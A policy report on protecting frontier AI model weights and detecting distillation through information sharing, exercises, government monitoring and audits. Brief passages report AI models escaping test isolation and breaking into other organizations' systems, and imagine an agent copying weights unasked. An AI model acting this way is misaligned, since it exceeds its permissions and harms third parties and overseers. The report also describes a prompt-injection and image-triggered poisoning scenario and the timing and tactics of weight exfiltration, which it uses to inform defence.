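The best-known use of the agreement concerns distillation, which lets a company copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. The copier sends a strong model a very large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that distillation is a normal way to make a cheaper model when the original's developer allows it. It becomes adversarial when the copier breaks the developer's terms, for example by hiding behind thousands of accounts. Meserole worries most that the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards.

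OpenAI and Microsoft accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying from ChatGPT soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Outside experts later suspected that an updated R1 had learned from Google's Gemini. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that DeepSeek was one of them. If all these claims are right, DeepSeek copied from three American rivals, each of which could see only the copying from its own models.

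That is a good reason to share, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on April 6 that the three companies had begun to do so through the Forum. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the companies were exchanging information to detect distillation attempts. The companies don't seem to have published what they shared. The most useful items would probably be patterns in the copiers' questions and the addresses and payment details behind their accounts.

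It is also unclear how well the cooperation worked. The number of accounts one company closed because of another's tip would be direct evidence of detection. But the copier could open new accounts, so the companies would also need to check how quickly it returned and whether the copying became slower or more expensive.

### Why antitrust law limited the exchange

Competitors can break antitrust law by sharing information that helps them fix prices or divide up customers. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued a statement reassuring companies about sharing cyber threat information, but it did not cover information that might reveal important business details or affect prices, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from FDD, a national security think tank. Evidence of distillation falls close to this exception because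 it consists of what customers bought and how they used it.

Suppose a developer notices 2,000 new accounts that send programming questions around the clock and are paid for with the same few cards. The table gives a rough judgment of what the developer could safely tell a competitor.

| What it might share | How this would help | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern of the questions | The competitor can search for similar ones | Low |
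| The accounts' email and internet addresses | The competitor can look for the same buyer at once | Fairly low, though customers' privacy matters too |
| How much the accounts bought, and at what price | It shows the size of the campaign | High |
| A joint plan to ban the buyer | The buyer can't just move to another company | High, since a joint refusal to sell may count as a boycott |

The first two items are also the most useful for detection, so a carefully designed exchange could leave out the others and lose little. Each company can still ban the buyer, provided it decides alone. But lawyers have to approve each case, and they have little recent guidance.

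Biden administration officials withdrew the agencies' general guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors, according to Bloomberg's *US Regulators Plan Guide for When Business Rivals Can Share Data* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the agencies had also withdrawn policies for the healthcare industry that protected some kinds of information exchange. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public to help write new guidance. At the same time they signaled that they would keep pursuing companies for sharing competitively sensitive information, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). State attorneys general can also bring cases, and *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* lists information sharing among their priorities.

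OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still unsure what they could lawfully share when they began cooperating, according to comments from the International Center for Law & Economics to the agencies. The center, which generally favors light regulation, quotes Anthropic as saying that clearer rules would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards." The companies have an interest in blaming the law for whatever they don't share. Still, the uncertainty seems real, and new guidance with a few worked examples would take the government very little effort.

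Antitrust law should be much less of an obstacle to sharing warnings about stolen weights than to sharing warnings about distillation. The address of a server that an intruder used is plainly a cyber threat indicator, and the 2015 information-sharing law lets competitors exchange those as long as Congress keeps renewing it. Distillation by a customer who pays for answers and then breaks the terms of service is harder to fit into that law. FDD wants Congress to amend it to cover cooperation among AI companies explicitly, and the agencies to issue a new opinion on distillation.

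### What became of the AI-ISAC

FDD also wants the government to speed up work on the AI-ISAC. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, together with a White House cyber office and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the AI-ISAC would be the first such center for a technology instead of an industry. Under the plan, it would share information on AI security "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", so a bank or a hospital might learn from it about a new kind of AI-written malware. Protecting developers' weights would be at most part of its work.

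IT-ISAC, the technology industry's own center, objected to creating a separate center for AI threats. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argued that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up separate centers for phishing or malware. It added that the government could already send warnings about AI to the existing ISACs, which know how each industry works. This is a strong argument against a new center for AI-enabled attacks on organizations other than AI developers, but a weaker one against a center for the developers themselves, who have an unusual asset to protect and would have to compare details that members of a general technology forum might not understand.

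On February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described the work on an AI information-sharing center as an "ongoing policy dialogue". He said a draft memo with several options was circulating and that he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. The government wanted to avoid duplicating private groups and to satisfy the industry enough that companies wouldn't set up a parallel group later. The Forum's agreement was almost a year old at the time of his remarks.

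An executive order in June led instead to Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for AI-related cyber threats, which the White House announced on July 14, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). CyberScoop reported that, according to the White House, Gold Eagle was already receiving reports of software flaws and deciding which patches were most urgent. This should help AI developers somewhat, since their servers run much of the same software as everyone else's. But developers can't learn from a list of urgent patches whether a spy already has an engineer's password.

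*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a report that urged the government to create a more permanent arrangement by treating AI as critical infrastructure, like electricity or water, with CISA as its lead agency. That would give AI companies access to more federal services and tools.

The White House took a different approach. In early October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using the administration's newer term for AI. It would coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). CISA, whose official had been giving the updates on the AI-ISAC, had no visible role. It was still absent a month later, and experts thought the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it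 (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*).

The task force may still revive the AI-ISAC or replace it. At a meeting on November 12, members discussed national standards for AI developers that would cover reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026), which relied on Reuters. No decision has been made public.

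If one body handles both threat-sharing and mandatory incident reporting, it could recreate the problem that NERC has with the E-ISAC. A developer that shares an early warning might worry that it has also admitted to a reportable incident. The Frontier Model Forum's May brief warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. The Forum has no part in mandatory reporting, according to its slides of the same title, presented at a government workshop that month.

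### The Forum beside the E-ISAC

The Forum's work resembles the E-ISAC's in outline, but the companies, their attackers and the organization that connects them are all very different.

| | E-ISAC | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 1,800 owners, operators and partners | Six companies |
| Competition | Little, since most utilities have their own territory | Intense |
| Likely attack | Often the same method against many utilities | Possibly a campaign designed for one company |
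| Regulator | Part of NERC, which enforces the rules | None |
| Watch desk | Staffed day and night | No public sign of one |
| Secret intelligence | Established contacts with the agencies | Still exploring how to share with the government |

A small membership has some advantages. Six security chiefs can know one another personally, and no bulletin has to suit both a giant utility and a cooperative with one security employee. All six companies can also afford staff to act on a warning, which many small utilities can't.

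But a members-only agreement leaves out other companies that hold valuable models or can become victims. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that its own models bypassed isolation controls during security tests in July 2026 and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face isn't a member of the Forum, and neither are most of the cloud companies, chip suppliers and contractors through which a spy might reach a developer. The Forum has said since February 2026 that it wants to try sharing with other frontier AI companies, but it doesn't seem to have announced any participants.

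Competition makes sharing harder but doesn't rule it out. TeleInfoToday (2026) reported that some of the largest American telephone companies, which compete for the same customers and are also targets of foreign spies, formed a private ISAC in 2026. AI developers may have more to lose from a leak than utilities do, because their customers can quickly switch to a rival after a break-in and a utility's customers usually can't.

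### Anonymity with six members

The E-ISAC's practice of removing the victim's name would therefore be valuable to AI developers, but it wouldn't work as well among so few companies. When a bulletin reaches 1,800 organizations, a reader is unlikely to guess which one was the victim. A Forum member that receives an anonymous report knows that the victim is one of five companies, and a mention of a particular cloud service or chip may reveal which one. Three companies were reported to be cooperating on distillation, so each would have only two to choose from.

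Stricter rules on use protect such a small group better, because the other members can probably guess the victim anyway, and the victim needs to know that they can't exploit the information. The Forum's list of permitted uses is meant to provide that assurance. How well it works depends on whether the agreement penalizes misuse and whether anyone checks for it, and the Forum hasn't said.

Each developer could also give the Forum the internet addresses behind its suspicious accounts and logins, and the Forum could tell the developers only which addresses appeared on more than one list. A developer whose addresses matched nobody else's would reveal nothing to its rivals. But each developer would have to trust the Forum with its full list, and the method would find only attackers who use the same address against more than one developer.

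### How much pooling can add

Six developers can usually detect a careless attacker if each is good at detection. Suppose an attacker uses the same server against all six, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of noticing, compared with 5 percent in the CRISP example. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7^6, or about 88 percent, compared with 79 percent for the 30 utilities. If each developer had only a 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one of the six notices would be about 26 percent.

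These numbers apply only if the attacker reuses something. A state that wants one company's weights can study that company's staff and suppliers for a year, rent a server for that operation alone, and never touch the other five. The weights may be worth billions of dollars, so the extra cost would be trivial by comparison. The victim then has only its own 30 percent chance, however well the Forum works.

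Sharing is more likely to work against distillation than against weight theft. Someone copying a model through distillation has to send a huge number of questions, and has a reason to buy answers from several companies because their models have different strengths. Since each purchase leaves a record, the Forum's cooperation on distillation could succeed, but this would not show that the same cooperation would catch a spy who steals weights.

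Sharing can still help against a tailored attack by teaching other developers the method used. If a spy got in by posing as a contractor who repairs cooling equipment, the other five developers could check their own contractors, even though the next spy would use a different name.

### A legal shield and a watch desk

The legal protection transfers best, because the 2015 law already covers indicators of a break-in. But AI developers lack clear protection for sharing information about distillation and for wider discussions with officials. ANCHOR-CI, the Department of Homeland Security's new framework for meetings between government and industry, omits the legal protections of its predecessor, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Meserole asked Congress for guidance on antitrust and export controls, and on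 when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give the government.

The Forum isn't housed with a regulator, so it doesn't need a code of conduct like the E-ISAC's. Developers therefore lack one of the main reasons utilities have for keeping quiet. But without a regulator, nobody can require a developer to fix a weakness it has admitted to, or to take part at all.

A shared round-the-clock watch desk would also be useful to frontier AI developers. Unlike small utilities, large developers can afford their own, but a security team that finds an intruder at 3 a.m. still needs to reach someone at the other five companies who has the authority to act. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy a terabyte of weights in a little over two hours, so a warning sent when the office opens may be too late. A shared desk with four or five employees would cost each of the six companies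 less than one salary.

The E-ISAC's access to intelligence agencies is the hardest feature to reproduce. When a state attacks only one developer, no competitor will have seen the attack, so the warning has to come from someone who watches the attackers. The utility in Littleton, for example, learned of its intruders through a call from the FBI. Meserole says many AI developers already have voluntary channels to the government, including to CAISI, and would rather strengthen these than build new institutions. That is probably faster, but CAISI specializes in testing models, and a developer with spies on its network needs to hear from an agency that tracks them.

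## Exercises and government-assisted monitoring for AI developers

A call from such an agency helps only if someone at the developer can act on it before the files are stolen. An exercise can test that. Governments have held a few exercises on AI security since 2024, but no public account describes one about the theft of model weights.

### The exercises held so far

CISA ran the first US exercise on June 13, 2024, bringing more than 50 AI experts from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, for four hours. The companies included Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Participants discussed how they would share information and work together after an attack on a system that uses AI. CISA didn't disclose the scenario at the time, which is normal for a tabletop exercise.

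The second exercise, that September, simulated an incident in the financial sector. It also tested a draft playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were adopting AI, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA wanted to find gaps in companies' and agencies' response plans and learn what information each side needed from the other.

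The clearest result of the two exercises is the playbook CISA published in January 2025, which gives AI companies a written procedure for voluntarily reporting incidents and weaknesses. CISA doesn't seem to have published how many companies have used it, or whether they share information any faster. The agency has since moved its announcement of the playbook to an archive of material that "may not reflect current policy or programs", a standard label for old pages that doesn't mean it has dropped the playbook. But CISA has lost about 1,000 people since then, so fewer staff are left to respond to companies that report.

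France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, held a more elaborate exercise on February 11, 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its *AI & Cyber* (2025) describes a scenario with two attacks involving the same fictional AI supplier. In the first, criminals exploit a published flaw in the supplier's open-source office assistant and use prompt injection (slipping instructions into text the AI reads) to extract confidential files from a finance company. In the second, a state attacker already inside the supplier's network poisons a model that an airport uses to monitor its cameras. When the attacker later shows the cameras a certain image, the model raises a false alarm and the airport evacuates.

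An attacker who could alter one of the supplier's private models could probably have copied it too, but the scenario doesn't cover this. The organizers' diagram seems to put the state attacker's first moves in "concealed time", before play begins. The players therefore practiced handling the consequences of a break-in more than detecting one, which is also GridEx's main weakness.

Companies' private exercises are harder to judge. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been planning for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe, which they expect to be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises", and Anthropic declined to comment. But the planning Curi describes is mostly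 political, and focuses on educating members of Congress before a crisis leads them to write new laws. The companies may also rehearse responding to the theft of model weights, and would have good reason to keep those exercises secret.

### How long a theft takes

A developer can't get stolen weights back. It can only close the route the thief used and warn the government about what the model can do. An exercise for developers should therefore spend much less time on recovery than GridEx does and much more on detection and the first few hours.

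The transfer time depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. In general, a file of S bytes takes 8S/B seconds to transfer over a connection that carries B bits per second.

A thief can shorten the transfer time by storing each parameter less precisely, usually with some loss of quality. At half a byte per parameter, the same model takes up 250 gigabytes and can be copied out in 33 minutes. The developer can slow the theft by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At 10 megabits per second, the full terabyte would take more than nine days.

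A thief may still choose to go slowly, taking 10 gigabytes a day for 100 days, because each day's transfer would look much more like ordinary traffic. A developer needs to practice for both fast and slow thefts. An exercise built around a fast theft is easier to run and mainly tests whether staff can make a decision at night. Practicing for a slow theft tests whether the monitoring works at all.

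### A weight-theft exercise in five injects

Unlike the injects in GridEx, at least the first two should be real, unannounced events on the network. A few trusted people could create a one-terabyte file of random numbers, label it as a model, and store it with the same protections as the real weights. A hired red team would then try, without the night shift's knowledge, to copy it to a server that the company controls.

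| Time | Inject | Decision it forces | What an observer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 p.m. | An engineer's account opens the dummy file for the first time | Whether to investigate at all | Minutes until a person looks at the alert, if there is one |
| 10:40 p.m. | Data start leaving at one gigabit per second, labeled as a backup | Whether to cut the connection before knowing what it is | Who had the authority, and how much had left by then |
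| 11:30 p.m. | The engineer answers the phone and says she is at home asleep | Whether to treat her as a victim or a suspect | Which of her passwords and keys still work an hour later |
| 12:15 a.m. | The cloud provider sees similar traffic from a second data center | Whether to take a model offline while customers are using it | Whether the provider's night number worked |
| 8:00 a.m. | An FBI agent calls about a server the thief used | Whom to tell, and how much | Whether the warning to other developers has an address they can search for |

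The transfer would finish at about 12:53 a.m. It has sent 375 gigabytes by the time the engineer answers the phone and 713 by the time the cloud provider calls. A team that cuts the connection at 11:30 therefore prevents more than 60 percent of the file from getting out. Part of a model is worth much less than all of it because it won't run properly with layers missing, although a state with enough computing power might try to rebuild them.

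The number of gigabytes transferred out before someone cut the connection is an unusually good measure of an exercise, and the company can compare it with the result of an exercise six months later. But a team could get a perfect score by cutting every large transfer, so the planners should schedule a genuine backup for the same night and penalize the team for stopping it.

They might also vary who the thief is. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet during evaluations and got into other organizations' systems without permission. In the exercise, the account that opens the file could belong to one of the company's own AI agents. The staff would then have to work out whether a spy had taken over the agent or the agent was doing something nobody had asked for. Cutting the connection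 is the right first step in either case, but the next step depends on the answer, because a spy may have other accounts and a misbehaving agent may have copies running elsewhere in the company.

A bad exercise result is more informative than a good one, because a night shift that misses a hired red team would almost certainly miss a foreign intelligence service. Catching the red team doesn't show that the shift would stop a better attacker.

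### Fitting CRISP to an AI developer

An exercise lasts a night or two, while a spy can act at any time. CRISP's sensors run all year, and a frontier developer could easily afford what a utility pays for them. But some parts of the program would suit developers much better than others.

| Part of CRISP | What a developer would need | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor outside the office firewall | Records from the machines that hold weights, many of them in rented data centers | Poorly |
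| National laboratory | Analysts who understand how developers store and move models | Fairly well, after some training |
| Comparison with classified intelligence | The same | Very well |
| Private briefing | Cleared staff whom officials can reach at night | Well |

The sensor is the weakest part because developers send out so much data. Suppose a developer's model gives 2 billion answers a day, averaging four kilobytes each, for a total of eight terabytes. A thief who took 10 gigabytes a day would add only 0.125 percent, which a laboratory that looked only at the total would miss.

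Developers also rent much of their computing from cloud companies. If a thief copies weights from a rented server straight to a server abroad, a sensor at the developer's office records nothing, because the data never pass through the office. The cloud company would have to supply the records. It probably already has them, but it would need the developer's permission and a way to leave out other customers' data.

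Privacy is also a problem, because an AI developer's border traffic includes the internet addresses of everyone who uses its chatbot and when they use it, whereas a utility's comes mostly from its own staff and suppliers. Many users would object to the developer sending this data to a government laboratory, even if it left out the content of their conversations.

Excluding customer traffic from the program would solve most of the privacy problem and much of the volume problem. The program could then cover staff logins and the machines that store weights. Those machines seldom have a good reason to connect directly to the internet, since other computers can pass customers' questions to them. A direct connection from one of them to an unknown server would be suspicious even without secret intelligence, and the developer could block it automatically. But the machines that answer customers also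 need a copy of the weights, so a clever thief could send the weights out through customer traffic, which the program would not monitor.

No such sensor would catch an employee who copies files to a drive and walks out with it. Insiders are one of the most likely ways for a state to obtain weights, because it can bribe or threaten someone who already has access. Most defenses against this are internal to the company, which can let fewer people read the files, require two people to approve any copy, and search bags at the data center.

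The government could add most by comparing developers' network data with classified intelligence. This comparison is most useful in the months before a theft, when intruders are still exploring. If it shows that an engineer's account logged in from a foreign spy service's server, the developer can remove the intruders before they steal any weights. Once the copying starts, the comparison has to be very fast, and a briefing the next morning would come too late. Even an automated alert that took 15 minutes, the slower end of what CRISP managed in its early years, would arrive after intruders copying at one gigabit per second had taken 113 gigabytes.

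### Existing government services and RAND's security levels

Two federal programs already do some of this for other companies. The Cybersecurity Collaboration Center at the National Security Agency (NSA) offers firms with Pentagon contracts free services, including threat intelligence, scans for exposed systems, and a filter that stops computers from looking up the names of known hostile servers. The filter is cheap and needs no sensor, but a thief can get around it by using a server's numerical address, which needs no lookup, or by registering a new name. A developer with a defense contract can probably get these services now.

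CISA's CyberSentry program is closer to CRISP. It puts sensors on the office and control networks of selected infrastructure operators that volunteer. Funding and contracts have caused it more trouble than technology has. In July 2025, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory stopped analyzing CyberSentry's data because an agreement with the government had lapsed, though CISA said the program continued. An AI developer that relied on those analysts would have had to replace them immediately.

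According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), the executive order behind Gold Eagle gave the NSA a role in that clearinghouse too. But Gold Eagle deals with software flaws and doesn't monitor anyone's network.

How much of this help a developer needs depends on whom it is trying to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the policy research organization RAND, defines five security levels. A developer at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at level 2 can stop most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target. Level 3 covers criminal gangs and insiders, level 4 covers the standard operations of the most capable states, and level 5 covers those states' top-priority operations.

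RAND judged that developers could not yet achieve level 5, and that they would probably need help from the national security agencies to do so. Among other measures, it proposed a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, so that stealing them would take days or longer instead of hours. A developer can install such a limit without secret information, but it can't find out alone which of its suppliers a foreign intelligence service has bribed, or test itself against the methods the service reserves for its most important targets. CRISP-style monitoring would therefore meet one part of level 5's requirements, and probably not the largest.

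METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that every policy it studied committed the developer to securing model weights against more sophisticated thieves as its models became more dangerous. The companies write these policies themselves, so a company that finds the next level of security too expensive can rewrite its promise.

### Whether developers would trust the government

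The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which has been in court with Anthropic, one of the developers the NSA would help. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, partly because it accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

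Anthropic and the NSA's defenders may both still want the agency to share warnings with the company. But Anthropic's lawyers would have to consider what else the Pentagon could do with a daily record of the company's outside connections. The designation could also make it harder for Anthropic to qualify for services meant for defense contractors.

The other developers also have reasons to be careful. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited sources who said in July that the administration had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models, a choice that developers used to make themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August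 but didn't publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that outsiders couldn't tell which models the framework covered or even who had access to the text. A monitoring program would need a published agreement that sets out who may search the records and for what.

The government could also leave the records at the developer's site and search them there with a sealed machine that holds its classified list. Only the matches would leave the site. The developer would disclose very little, but the government would have to trust the machine to keep the list secret.

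Scrambling both sides' lists of addresses with the same one-way formula and comparing the results would be simpler, but it wouldn't protect the lists. The older and still common type of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so an ordinary computer can scramble all of them and look up the matches. Better cryptographic methods, known as private set intersection, reveal only the entries the two lists share. These would be much better suited to a few thousand staff logins a day than to billions of customer connections.

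Most large utilities joined CRISP despite similar worries, but none of them was suing the government over whether the utility could be trusted with its own product.

### What the accord's auditors would check

While these programs remain ideas, outside audits are about to begin. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under its four layers, each company is to run internal controls on its models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them independently, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*),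 but nobody can fine a company that ignores it.

The companies agreed to hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. Their board committees will aim to meet by the same January date. But the auditors have no set date to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

The larger gap is that the audits may not cover protection against model theft. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the accord's text. It describes controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, and to make sure that models don't hack into other systems. The reproduced text doesn't address people hacking in to steal a model. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force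 sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House's December statement has the auditor "monitor model safety", which could easily leave out the security of the servers where models are stored.

Earlier promises covered theft. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies promised to invest in cybersecurity and protection against insiders, and to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property. Companies that signed the AI Seoul Summit commitments (2024) made much the same pledge, but no outside auditor had to check it. The 2026 accord provides for an outside auditor but does not cover theft.

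A company could fix this by adding a paragraph to the auditor's contract, ideally before signing it. The auditor could then check how many people can read the weights, whether the logs record every copy, and whether the company has met the security level in its own policy. Under the published text, auditors report to the board committee and the company doesn't have to release their findings, so outsiders might learn no more than they do from a utility's CIP audit. Amazon and Microsoft, which rent computing to AI developers, didn't sign the accord, so an auditor may need their cooperation to inspect some of the most important servers.

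An exercise can test whether the night shift would cut the connection in time, which even a well-written audit can't show. But it tests only the routes its planners thought of, and nobody has to fix the problems it reveals. Monitoring runs year-round, but it helps only if someone acts on the warnings.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a spy has a 40 percent chance of reaching the weights. The developer has a 50 percent chance of noticing the copying early enough, and if it does, its staff have a 40 percent chance of stopping it in time. Suppose also that an audit of the storage servers lowers the spy's chance of reaching the weights to 20 percent, monitoring raises the chance of noticing to 80 percent, and exercises raise the staff's chance of stopping him to 80 percent.

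| What the developer adds | Chance that the spy gets the weights |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% |
| Monitoring only | 27% |
| Exercises only | 24% |
| An audit that covers weights | 16% |
| Exercises and monitoring | 14% |
| All three | 7% |

Monitoring does little by itself, because staff who have never practiced waste most of the extra warnings. Monitoring and exercises together cut the risk by about 18 percentage points, more than the 13-point sum of their separate effects. The audit is the best single measure in this example, but only if it covers the weights. An audit that checks only how the model behaves would leave the spy's chance at 32 percent.
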